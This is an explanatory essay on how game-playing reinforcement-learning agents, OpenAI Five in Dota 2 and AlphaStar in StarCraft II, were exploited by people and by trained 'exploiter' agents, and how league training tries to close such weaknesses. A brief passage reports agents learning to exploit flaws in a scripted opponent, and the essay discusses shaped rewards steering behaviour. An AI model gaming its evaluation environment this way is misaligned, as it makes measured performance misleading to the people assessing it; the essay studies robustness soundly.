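OpenAI thought it could fix all of these in the same way as the wand, by adding them to training. It didn't expect this to work for the five-player game, where an agent would have to cope with "totally weird and wacky situations" that it had never seen.

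Self-play also produced an odd tactic that week. A new version of the bot lost a lot of health at the start of each game, and the team considered going back to an older version before finding that the bot was baiting its copies into attacking too eagerly. With more self-play, the copies learned to counter the bait, which fixed the problem. In the meantime, OpenAI used Monday's bot for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game.

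### The losses of August 2018

OpenAI Five played its first games against professional teams a year later. Berner and colleagues list the results, with the length of each game:

| Date | Opponents | Agent's record | Wins took | Losses took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Strong players, mostly former professionals | 2–1 | 22 and 25 min | 36 min |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | 1–2 | 17 min | 39 and 49 min |
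| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | – | 52 and 46 min |
| October 2018 to February 2019 | Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance, in private | 10–0 | 17 to 49 min | – |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 38 and 21 min | – |

In eight games in August 2018, OpenAI Five won only short games. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the agent's early style of play, which depended on winning group fights. By October it could also win games longer than 48 minutes.

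The agent's loss on 5 August, when the audience chose its heroes, isn't evidence of a gap in training, because it had trained with random line-ups and had plenty of practice with bad ones. During the game, its estimate of its chance of winning rose from 2.9% to 17% at one point. It learned to make these estimates from self-play, so a copy of the agent with the humans' heroes would probably have beaten it too. The result also suggests that hero selection contributed to the agent's two wins that day, in games where it chose its own heroes.

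OpenAI Five lost this advantage at The International, where a third party chose the line-ups. OpenAI says the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) reports that it was strong in fights and roughly level on kills. The article adds that it rarely matched the humans' income, because it was worse at moving around the map and taking objectives. Both human teams also trapped its heroes in situations it didn't know how to escape. The agent probably got little practice against this style in training, because the copies it played against also looked for fights.

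In the game against paiN, the agent repeatedly tried to kill Roshan, the neutral monster. This sometimes gave important heroes an extra life, but at other times it left the agent's own territory undefended. The shaped reward may explain the habit. In Berner and colleagues' reward table, every hero on the team gets 5 points when one of them picks up the *aegis*, the item that grants the extra life. After 20 minutes the time weighting reduces this to 1.8 points, which is still more than twice the reward for an outer tower. The randomised health described earlier may also have contributed, because the agent usually practised on a Roshan weaker than the real one. However, it could see his health, so it could have learned to tell the difference.

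The timing was also bad for the agent. Only five days before the first game, OpenAI moved it to a new version of Dota 2 with new items and abilities. That same week, OpenAI replaced the five invulnerable couriers with a single vulnerable one. In the last few days, the team also frantically changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the network. Berner and colleagues list these learning rate changes among their "bloopers".

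OpenAI thought the agent needed more training, bug fixes and fewer scripts, and didn't blame the courier for the losses. More training clearly helped. The agent that beat OG had used eight times as much computation as the one that played at The International, and OpenAI reports that it won 99.9% of its games against that older agent. The comparison favours the newer agent, though, because they played on a version of Dota 2 that the older one had never trained on.

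### The Arena

OpenAI Five's two wins against OG couldn't show whether someone with more time would find a weakness. Irpan reports that N0tail, one of OG's players, said after the match that his team would take at least one game out of five and would win "very very reliably" after 50 games. Irpan expected the public to find some odd strategy that the agent couldn't handle, because so many people would be trying.

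OpenAI let anyone register to play against OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called the Arena that used the same pool of 17 heroes. Players could also team up with the agent, which a later section covers. During the event, the developers explained in a Reddit question-and-answer session, opened by team member nadipity, that they had frozen the network a few days earlier. It wouldn't have learned much from the public anyway, since all the Arena games up to that point contained less play than about one minute of training.

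The players did learn, and they shared their findings on Reddit and Discord. Vice's *We Will Win* quotes the Swedish player Niklas "Wagamama" Högström on the bots: "They are not learning, but we humans are."

OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 games, or 99.4%. Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins. The 99.4% figure is slightly too high because people often gave up early, sometimes right after choosing heroes, and Berner and colleagues counted all 3,140 abandoned games as wins for the agent. Without those games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, but leaving them out makes the rate slightly too low, since many of the teams that quit were probably losing.

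The more serious problem is that the average team played only 2.3 games, so the win rate describes how the agent did against people with little experience of playing it, whereas N0tail's prediction was about what happens after 50 games. The first human win came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won in about 45 minutes.

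GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. This overestimates how often a good team could expect to win, because only teams that had won were counted. If the 24% is calculated from all their games combined, these teams played about 175 games, or six each, which is more than most teams played.

One team won ten games in a row, which leaves 32 wins for the other 28 winning teams, so nearly all of those won only once. However, Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams won three straight games each, which would require at least 34 wins among those 28 teams. Engadget's count is possible if there were only 22 winning teams, as Player.One reports.

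### Split-pushing

The team with ten straight wins reportedly used the same plan each time, called *split-pushing*. The players spread out over the three lanes and attack buildings in several places at once. When the enemy comes for one of them, that player retreats while the others keep attacking. The defending team can either stay together and protect only one place at a time, or split up and lose its advantage in group fights.

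According to ONE Esports, the human players carried out the plan by avoiding group fights and killing the agent's creeps before they reached the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby, so the agent's heroes couldn't break in even as a group. The humans also used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to hit a building and get away. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they could reach the agent's ancient, they destroyed it quickly because the agent was slow to return and defend.

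One possible explanation is that self-play produced few opponents that refused to fight. The agent was very good at group fights, so its copies had good reason to seek them too. The agent's history gives some support for this, since early versions fell far behind whenever an enemy avoided them.

However, the final agent had encountered parts of this strategy in training. It had learned to avoid fights when behind, so its copies must sometimes have done this in training games. The random lane assignments also forced heroes apart for part of many games. If inexperience is the explanation, the agent probably lacked experience against teams that combined all three tactics: refusing to fight from the beginning, cutting off the creeps and sending single heroes against buildings.

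Self-play may have had trouble discovering that combination. Policy-gradient training improves play in small steps, and a team halfway between grouping up and splitting up may play worse than a team that fully commits to either. A Reddit user raised this point in nadipity's session. A developer answered that nobody could say how far apart the two strategies were for the network, so switching from one to the other did not necessarily require a large change.

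The agent's weakness against invisibility may have a different cause. Players normally deal with invisible heroes by buying items that reveal them, but a script bought the agent's items. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Vice that some of the weaknesses people exploited came from the scripted parts. More self-play could not have fixed those. But in a tweet quoted by ONE Esports, he wrote that the agent could still learn to handle invisibility. The 17 heroes included Riki, who can turn invisible, but Berner and colleagues mention that humans and the agent played him very differently. The agent may therefore have had little practice against invisibility as people use it.

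The agent was also poor at placing *wards*, small objects that let a team see part of the map. This is a serious handicap against opponents who are spread out and hiding. N0tail had also noticed flaws in how the agent handled vision.

Nobody has separated these causes. A direct test would be to train the agent against split-pushing teams and see whether it stopped losing to them, then repeat this with a better shopping script, but OpenAI retired the agent from competition instead.

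### How easy was it to exploit?

Brockman told GamesBeat that, with the whole internet trying, nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from." Ten wins in a row seem to contradict him, but it helps to separate two questions he raised with Vice while the Arena was still running. The first was whether top teams could learn to beat the agent consistently, and the second was whether anyone could find an exploit that would let even low-ranked teams win.

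At least one team learned to beat OpenAI Five consistently, winning ten games in a row. If each game had been a coin toss, the team would have won all ten in a given run about once in 1,000 tries. Even allowing for any earlier losses, the team was very likely the favourite by the end.

The evidence for an easy exploit is much weaker. The 115 players who beat the agent had an average rating of 6,500, according to GamesBeat, and by OpenAI's 2018 figures, 5,500 was enough for the top 1%. An easy trick would also have spread and raised the human win rate, which barely changed. Humans had won 9 of 1,932 games (0.5%) when Vice published its article, and they won 33 of the remaining 5,325 (0.6%). So the shared lists of weaknesses had little effect on the average team, although the best method may have appeared too late for others to copy.

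Brockman was therefore right about easy exploits, as far as three days of play can show. He also said the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems "robust and hard to subvert". The event is weak evidence for that, because one team with a repeatable plan seems to have become the favourite within a weekend. It was also a mild test compared with playing against programs trained specifically to beat one frozen agent, which a later section describes.

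### What the agent failed to learn

Other weaknesses showed up during training, before any human exploited them. Many appeared when the developers let the agent control an action that a script had handled. The agent's early misuse of buyback, described above, is one example. Even when the team introduced a new action gradually, the agent's rating sometimes fell, so they went back and tried again more slowly.

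An agent can also stop using a new action. Suppose the action helps in one situation out of a hundred and does harm in the others. Most early attempts will turn out badly, so training makes the action less probable. Soon the agent hardly ever tries it, even in the situation where it would help, so it can't learn that the action helps there. Berner and colleagues occasionally saw this happen, and they note that the agent could then also fail to learn, or forget, anything else that depended on the action.

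The standard protection is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. The training objective gains an extra term

c · S, where S = −Σ π(a | o) log π(a | o)

The sum runs over all actions a, and S is largest when they are all equally probable. In small experiments, c = 0.01 worked best. With no bonus the agent learned more slowly, and with a much larger one its play was too random. OpenAI Five's training started with c = 0.01 and ended with c = 0.001, so the bonus gave the least protection late in training, when several of the new actions were added.

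Some failures came from how scripts and learned behaviour interacted. Players saw the agent place several wards on the same spot, which is useless. In nadipity's session, the developers suggested that the shopping script kept giving heroes wards they didn't need, and that the heroes dropped them to make room for better items. In 2018 the agent had also tended to drop wards in whatever direction it was walking. OpenAI suspected this happened because the network used the same output to choose where to walk and where to place a ward, and walking is far more common. The team gave wards their own output, but one developer thought the agent's warding had got worse by 2019 and called it a mystery.

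The hero Earthshaker was another weak point. His *Fissure* ability raises a temporary wall that blocks movement, and Berner and colleagues write that the agent had trouble with the wall's geometry. The agent did badly with Earthshaker in training games, so it rated him low when choosing heroes, although human players value him. A Reddit user claimed that the agent couldn't see the wall at all and noticed it only when a hero failed to get past. A developer agreed in general terms that the team had left some things out of the agent's observations. If the wall was one of them, more training games would have helped only a little.

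OpenAI also tried to expand the hero pool. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the new heroes had reached about the 95th percentile of human players, but they were improving too slowly to reach professional level before the OG match. OpenAI suggested that the network might be too small, that the training games might need better matchmaking, or that the new heroes might need extra time to catch up with heroes that had trained for longer.

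In a separate experiment, Berner and colleagues trained new agents from scratch with pools of different sizes and found that 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20% compared with 17. But they measured skill only in games that used the five heroes common to all the pools. The result shows that practising with 80 heroes hardly hurts an agent's play with those five, but not how well the agent played the other 75.

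Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) at Tencent, a Chinese games company, trained an agent to play 40 heroes, compared with OpenAI Five's 17. Their paper, *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Honor of Kings, a mobile game of the same type as Dota 2 but with shorter matches. They first trained separate networks on fixed line-ups, then trained a single network to imitate them all, and finally trained that network on random line-ups. There are about 4.9 million ways to form two teams of five from 17 heroes and about 214 billion from 40, so the agent can't have practised more than a small fraction of them. The result suggests that self-play could handle a larger pool in this kind of game, though not that the same method would have worked in Dota 2.

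### Randomization as a remedy

OpenAI's main defence against unfamiliar situations was to vary the training games. In March 2017, its first agent beat scripted bots but played poorly against humans. The team began to randomise properties such as health, speed and starting level, and OpenAI says the agent then started to beat people. Later, one tester kept beating the one-on-one bot until the team increased the randomisation.

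OpenAI Five also trained with random line-ups, and its heroes started with slightly different gold, experience, armour and other attributes. The scripts added, removed or swapped items in the usual purchases so that the agent would meet opponents with unfamiliar equipment. This applied the early-wand fix to every hero. But a team with random items tends to be weaker than one with a carefully designed set, so the practice was easier than it should have been.

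The method can be written as an average. Let φ stand for all the settings of one game, drawn from a distribution P that the designers choose, and let G(π, π′; φ) be the total reward that policy π can expect against an opponent π′ under those settings. Training then tries to maximise

E_(φ~P) [G(π, π′; φ)]

Randomizing φ puts the agent in situations that ordinary games would rarely reach, but the opponent π′ is still the agent itself or one of its earlier versions. A copy with extra armour and odd items may have to play differently, but it has learned from the same games and has the same tendencies. No setting of φ directly makes a team refuse every fight. Random lane assignments came closest, and they made little difference to the agent's rating. That rating came from games against other agents, so it couldn't show whether random lane assignments helped against humans who split up.

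### Surgery and the stronger agent that followed

The long training run may have limited the agent in another way. Over ten months, OpenAI performed surgery, the transfer of learned parameters to a new version, more than twenty times. The team wanted each new network to behave exactly like the old one at first. To enlarge a layer, they gave its new units random incoming weights but set their outgoing weights to zero. This left the next layer's output unchanged, and training could gradually put the new units to use. The weights on new observations also started at zero.

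This didn't work for the LSTM, because its units feed back into one another. When OpenAI doubled the LSTM's size, it instead gave the new connections very small random values. The stored older versions of the agent needed the same operation, and any damage would have made them weaker opponents for the rest of the run. Some operations also failed without an error message, and the developers noticed only when the agent began to behave strangely.

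Berner and colleagues estimate that without surgery, restarting training after each major change would have taken 40 months instead of ten. But the final agent stopped improving at a lower level than one trained from scratch could reach. Rerun, which was trained from scratch with about a fifth of the computation, won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

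Rerun's 98% win rate against OpenAI Five shows how far the agent that beat the world champions was from perfect play. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, that win rate is worth 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points a game. With the two sides equally placed, the value of the game is zero, so OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. Rerun achieved this without training specifically against OpenAI Five.

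Rerun's results don't show that it could withstand the tactics that worked in the Arena. It learned the same way, with the same scripts, and never faced the Arena's players. Because of non-transitivity, an agent can beat its predecessor almost every time and still lose to the same split-pushing team its predecessor lost to.

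## AlphaStar in StarCraft II: a league built to find weaknesses

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. OpenAI Five had practised only against its current and earlier versions, and presumably few of those played like the team that beat it ten times in a row. AlphaStar also practised against *exploiters*, agents that DeepMind trained to beat particular other agents rather than to play well in general. In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league on the game's official servers, but people still beat it, sometimes with fairly simple tricks.

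### Workers, armies and hidden information

In a standard match, two players each start with a small base and a few workers that collect resources. Players spend these resources on more workers, buildings, technology or soldiers. A player loses when all their buildings are destroyed. Building a worker uses resources immediately, and the worker gathers them back over the following minutes. A player who builds many workers is therefore weak for a while and richer later. Players call large-scale decisions like this *macro* and the control of individual units in a fight *micro*.

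Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. The game hides everything that a player's own units and buildings can't see, so a player has to *scout*, or send a unit to look, to find out what the opponent is preparing.

No army in StarCraft II beats every other army. DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* illustrates this with three Protoss units. Immortals beat Stalkers, Stalkers beat Void Rays, and Void Rays can fly out of reach of Immortals. An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these units indefinitely, as in rock-paper-scissors.

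StarCraft is also harder than rock-paper-scissors because most of its strategies work only after a lot of practice. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds some flying units and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so training steers it back to ground units. Its copies then never attack from the air, so it gets no practice defending against air attacks. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play, which includes all past opponents in training, didn't produce strong agents.

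### Imitating people first

DeepMind therefore started with human games, training a network on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% to predict each player's next action. The researchers usually also gave the network a summary of that player's strategy, called z, which lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, along with the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared later. The same network could then play many openings, depending on z. After further training on 16,000 wins by very strong players, and before any self-play, it ranked above 84% of human players.

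The agent was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Rewards were not discounted (γ = 1), so a win counted the same however long it took. AlphaStar had no equivalent of OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and towers, but the agent was penalized whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In some games the main agents also received extra reward for following a z from a human game. These additions kept human strategies in use during training. In its official matches, the final agent received no z and chose its own strategy.

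### Who plays whom

DeepMind calls its population of agents a *league*. It contained twelve agents that kept learning and a growing store of frozen copies of their earlier versions. The league produced almost 900 of these copies over 44 days of training.

| Agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen copies, 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and old main exploiters | Never |
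| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Current main agents, or their earlier versions while it is still weak | After every copy it adds |
| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All frozen copies | 25% chance after every copy it adds |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind entered in matches. A *main exploiter* looks for weaknesses in their current versions. When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reaches its time limit, it adds a copy of itself to the store and restarts from the imitation network. Restarting lets it find a new weakness without first unlearning the previous one. A *league exploiter* looks for strategies that no agent in the league can handle. It adds a copy of itself when it beats every frozen copy more than 70% of the time or reaches its own time limit.

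Exploiters don't need to be robust. One that wins with a single risky attack is useful even if any prepared opponent would beat it, because the main agents then have to learn to defend against that attack. DeepMind compares exploiters to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing the player's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

### Prioritised matchmaking

To avoid wasting games on old opponents that the agent nearly always beats, AlphaStar used *prioritised fictitious self-play*. Agent A meets the frozen opponent B with probability

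P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

where x_B is A's chance of beating B, f is a weighting function and the sum runs over all the candidates C. The default is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which gives most games to the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues leave the exponent p open, and a larger p concentrates the games more strongly.

Suppose p = 2 and A beats three old opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by this total gives the shares in the third column.

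| A's win rate | Uniform choice | f(x) = (1 − x)² | f(x) = x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The last column uses an alternative that favours even matches. AlphaStar applied it to main exploiters and to main agents that were struggling.

The default weighting matters most for rare weaknesses. Suppose A has 99 old opponents that it beats 90% of the time and one exploiter that it beats only 10% of the time. Under a uniform choice, A meets the exploiter in 1% of its games, and learning to beat it would raise A's average win rate by less than one percentage point. With p = 2, A meets the exploiter in 0.81/(0.99 + 0.81), or 45%, of its games. Vinyals and colleagues describe the scheme as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result rather than the average.

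### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts separately in shorter experiments on one map with only Protoss players. They rated the agents on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores 0, the easiest built-in bot 418 and the stronger "Elite" bot 603.

| What varied | Version | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| League composition | Main agents only | 1,540 |
| | Plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
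| | Plus league exploiters | 1,824 |
| Opponent selection | Uniform over old versions | 1,143 |
| | Prioritised over old versions | 1,273 |
| | Latest version only | 1,519 |
| | Half latest, half prioritised | 1,540 |
| Human data | None | 149 |
| | Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| | Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| | Plus the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
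| | Plus the human strategy summaries z | 1,540 |

Plain self-play against the latest version has a rating of 1,519, close to the half-and-half mixture's 1,540. But Vinyals and colleagues also measured each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training. This was 46% for plain self-play and about 70% for the other three methods. The agents trained by plain self-play had forgotten how to beat some of their predecessors, and their rating hardly reflected this. Agents trained by uniform fictitious self-play forgot little but improved slowly.

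Exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating by 284 points. They also made the whole league harder to exploit, as measured by *relative population performance*, which compares leagues when each plays its best mixture of agents. The score was 6% with main agents only, 35% with main exploiters added, and 62% with both main and league exploiters. The test opponents used for the Elo ratings included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, which probably helped the versions with exploiters because they had practised against similar opponents.

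Human data made a much larger difference than the league. The agent trained without it was weaker than the easiest built-in bot. AlphaStar is therefore good evidence that a league can improve and combine strategies that people already play, but poor evidence that self-play could have discovered those strategies with only a reward for winning.

### Workers and Oracles

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, five games to none each. DeepMind's January 2019 post announcing these results, *AlphaStar*, describes how strategies changed during that version's 14 days in the league. At first the agents favoured risky early attacks, called rushes, which gave way to slower plans as other agents learned to stop them. Some agents put more workers in a base than is customary. Others sacrificed two Oracles, flying units that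 are good at killing workers, to disrupt the opponent's economy.

Both choices give up something now for a later benefit. Extra workers delay the army, and losing the Oracles helps only if the opponent's lost income matters more than the two missing units. According to DeepMind, the workers strengthen AlphaStar's economy and the Oracles weaken the opponent's. In the same post, TLO says that AlphaStar "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head", but he and MaNa discuss its play in general and don't explain the extra workers. DeepMind reports no test of whether the extra workers helped AlphaStar win games.

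The later version's undiscounted reward made such investments easier to learn than in Dota 2, but the agents still had to predict which positions led to wins. During training, their value network received both players' observations, which made its predictions less noisy. The policy never received the opponent's observations.

Some of the unusual strategies in the December games had causes besides self-play. DeepMind gave the agents in that league different objectives to keep them varied, and some earned extra reward for building more of a particular unit. An agent with a strange army may have built it for that reward.

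### Strategy or speed?

Observers soon objected that AlphaStar had won by controlling its units faster and more precisely than a person can. Synced (2019) reports that in one game against MaNa, the two sides had almost equal resources until AlphaStar gained the advantage through its control of Stalkers. AlphaStar also read the positions of all visible units directly from the game, while a person has to move a camera around the map.

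DeepMind pointed to the average number of actions per minute, which was 277 for AlphaStar and 390 for MaNa. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) went through the recordings and found that this average can mislead. In their second game, MaNa was fastest early on, when he was rapidly switching between his workers and his main building for no obvious purpose, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle, where nearly every command had a use.

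Korzekwa then compared five-second bursts during combat. In 15 games between professionals, players typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and he couldn't confirm that anyone exceeded about 450 without padding. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat, so the figures are uncertain, but the gap is large enough to make speed a likely cause of the wins.

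DeepMind argued that better decisions explained the results. Its main evidence about the camera was a new version of AlphaStar that had to move the camera as people do. This version did almost as well as the original in internal tests. The comparison doesn't test the effect of click speed, and the internal ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents.

For the final version, DeepMind required AlphaStar to use the camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. On the official servers, AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than human players with every race: 200 versus 260 for Terran, 205 versus 234 for Protoss and 259 versus 317 for Zerg. TLO, who was by then advising DeepMind and is a co-author of the paper, considered these conditions fair. MaNa said that the limits made for compelling games, but that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

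One experiment also suggests that letting agents act faster can hinder their learning of strategy. When Vinyals and colleagues raised the limit on actions, the resulting agents were weaker. The researchers suspect that these agents spent their training refining unit control and explored fewer strategies.

### How MaNa won

MaNa played a rematch against the new version with the camera in a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) gives this version's estimated rating as over 7,000, higher than that of any professional AlphaStar had faced. But DeepMind hadn't tested this version against a professional before the broadcast, according to Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019).

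AlphaStar built a large army, mostly of Stalkers, and marched towards MaNa's base. MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base, an attack called a *drop*. The Escapist notes that AlphaStar could have ignored them and gone on to destroy MaNa's base. Instead it turned the whole army around to deal with them. AlphaStar kept bringing the army home as MaNa repeated the drops. This gave him time to build enough Immortals, the natural counter to Stalkers, and he won.

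Korzekwa considers three possible causes: the agent couldn't use the camera well, it had trained for too little time, or AlphaStar had always had this flaw and MaNa needed six games to find it. He favours the first two. The live agent had trained for only seven days, about as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those agents lost 94% of their games to the ones that later beat MaNa. It also tended to keep its forces together, perhaps because it could no longer watch two places at once.

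The December wins don't rule out the third cause, however, because DeepMind used a different agent for each game, drawn from the league's equilibrium mixture. MaNa met each agent only once, so he couldn't study it for a rematch. A mixture can be hard to exploit even if every agent in it has a serious weakness, just as the one-third mix in rock-paper-scissors is made up of moves that would each be exploitable if played every time.

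### Anonymous games on Battle.net

DeepMind tested the final version on Battle.net, the game's official online service, in the summer of 2019. It used a single network for each race, and the human players, who had agreed to take part, didn't know when they were facing it. Its ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three were at Grandmaster level and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, the agent won 61 of 90 games (68%) against high-ranking players.

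This is expert play, but somewhat below the level of the best professionals. Under Battle.net's model, a player rated r beats one rated s with a probability of about Φ((r − s)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. DeepMind estimated TLO's rating at 6,334 from his 200 most recent games. By this formula, AlphaStar would beat him 46% of the time with Protoss, 31% with Terran and 19% with Zerg.

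Some of AlphaStar's losses came from mistakes that people at this level rarely make. Korzekwa reviewed recordings from players who believed they had faced it. In these games, it walled itself into its own base, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a well-placed enemy unit, or stuck to a plan that was clearly failing. Huang, Wu and colleagues, whose own StarCraft agent is described below, reviewed the games DeepMind released and found that strong players had beaten AlphaStar easily with a *cannon rush*, in which a Protoss player builds gun turrets close to the opponent's base in the opening minutes. A player who scouts can spot the attack early, but AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively.

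Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. The cannon rush doesn't fit this criticism neatly, because it was popular early in the December league, and DeepMind included one among the 17 hand-picked strategies it used to test the final league's robustness. The main agents did better against these strategies as training went on. AlphaStar had probably encountered some forms of the cannon rush but failed against the way people carried it out, or failed to detect it in time.

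The anonymous games also left open how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play, which Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge they don't measure directly. An opponent who doesn't know whom they are playing can't prepare for that player's habits. Some people identified AlphaStar's accounts because three accounts had played exactly the same number of games, but DeepMind then began switching accounts.

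### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) give a general explanation of why training needs a population. They arrange all the strategies for a game by skill, with the worst at the bottom and the best at the top. The width at each height represents how many strategies beat one another in cycles. They propose that games people enjoy playing are shaped like a spinning top. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone, wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrow again near perfect play, where the result depends mostly on skill.

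Long cycles of strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first, provably exist in these games. Suppose each player can send n bits of information through their opening moves while either side can still win. Two strategies can use these bits to exchange identity numbers, then look up in a shared table which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. There are 2^n identities, and the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses among them, including a cycle through all of them. In Go, n is at least 1,000, and in ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota 2 it is at least 36,000. But no one would play this way to win, and the proof doesn't establish that cycles are shorter among the strongest strategies.

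The evidence for the shape is experimental. For small games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 agents of varying strength from standard search programs. They computed an equilibrium among these agents, put the agents used in it into a first group, and repeated the procedure with the remaining agents. In rock-paper-scissors, this procedure puts all three moves in one group, whereas in a game without cycles every group has a single member. The groups were largest at middling skill and small at low and high skill. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern for Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

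This shape would explain why small populations get stuck. If a population covers only some of the styles at its skill level, a new agent can beat all of them and still be no better overall. In the experiments, training cycled when few strategies were stored, but nearly always reached the best strategy when the number stored was above a critical threshold. The shape may also explain why imitation helped AlphaStar so much. An agent that starts with decent human play begins at a higher skill level, where there are fewer styles to cover.

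Vinyals and colleagues counted trios of agents in AlphaStar's league in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, each at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. There were three exploiters for every main agent in training, so most trios would include an exploiter anyway. But if the frozen copies had the same proportions, about one trio in 64 would contain only main agents, and that imbalance is far too small to explain a ratio of 15,000 to one.

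A weak, fragile strategy can still beat a particular strong agent, even one near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues give AlphaStar's exploiters and the tricks people used against OpenAI Five as examples. This can't happen in a simplified model where every strategy in one layer beats everything below it. For real games, though, they prove only that the best mixture of strategies from a higher group at least breaks even against the best mixture from a lower one. Their search programs could not find these fragile strategies because none of the programs trained against a specific opponent.

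### Later leagues

AlphaStar's league required a lot of computation, and other teams had trouble reproducing it. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that, on a smaller computing budget, giving exploiters as much practice as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per round. With less practice, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent. The copied league kept improving, but the developers found its strategies limited in both variety and strength. One of their remedies was to start exploiters from several different imitation networks.

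Other projects adapted the idea to their own games. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes a simpler league for simulated football, in which separate rewards let exploiters specialise in attack or defence. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) presents a method meant to train exploiters in fewer games. The underlying problem also arises without self-play. According to *SMAC-Hard* (2024), agents trained on a popular set of small StarCraft battles learned to exploit flaws in the scripted opponent because its behaviour varied so little.

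*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the most detailed revision, Tencent's ROA-Star. DeepMind had found that main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and Huang and colleagues saw the same decline in their own copy of AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues took the decline as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust, but Huang and colleagues concluded that the exploiters had become worse at finding weaknesses. An exploiter that restarts from human-level play and searches freely has little chance against a much stronger agent. The cannon rush losses support the second explanation, since weaknesses evidently remained.

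ROA-Star therefore assigns each exploiter a strategy to practise. Some exploiters start from the latest main agent and practise one of the human strategies with which it wins most often, looking for weaknesses in the details. Others start from the imitation network and practise a strategy that the main agent carries out badly. Huang and colleagues reward this second group for each correct unit or building only up to the first mistake, to keep them from collecting reward for the easy parts of a plan. Each exploiter keeps its strategy until its next reset, so it has time to become good at it.

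The second change encourages the agent to scout. A separate network predicts the opponent's hidden units, buildings and research from what the agent has seen. Every 30 seconds the agent earns a reward if these predictions have improved, as measured by the fall in their *cross-entropy*, which is high when the network gives the truth a low probability. There is no penalty if they get worse, because prediction becomes harder as a game goes on. The agent can adapt its own buildings to what it finds by scouting.

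After five days of training, Huang and colleagues scored each version by its lowest win rate against any of the others. Their copy of AlphaStar scored 6%. Adding only the new exploiters raised this to 21%, adding only the scouting and prediction raised it to 19%, and adding both raised it to 50%. After ten days, they tested the main agents against every agent in both leagues. The AlphaStar copy's win rate averaged 70% but fell to 1% against its hardest opponent, while ROA-Star's averaged 84% and fell no lower than 44%. The copy had far less training than DeepMind's original, so these figures compare the methods under limited training and don't measure how exploitable the original was.

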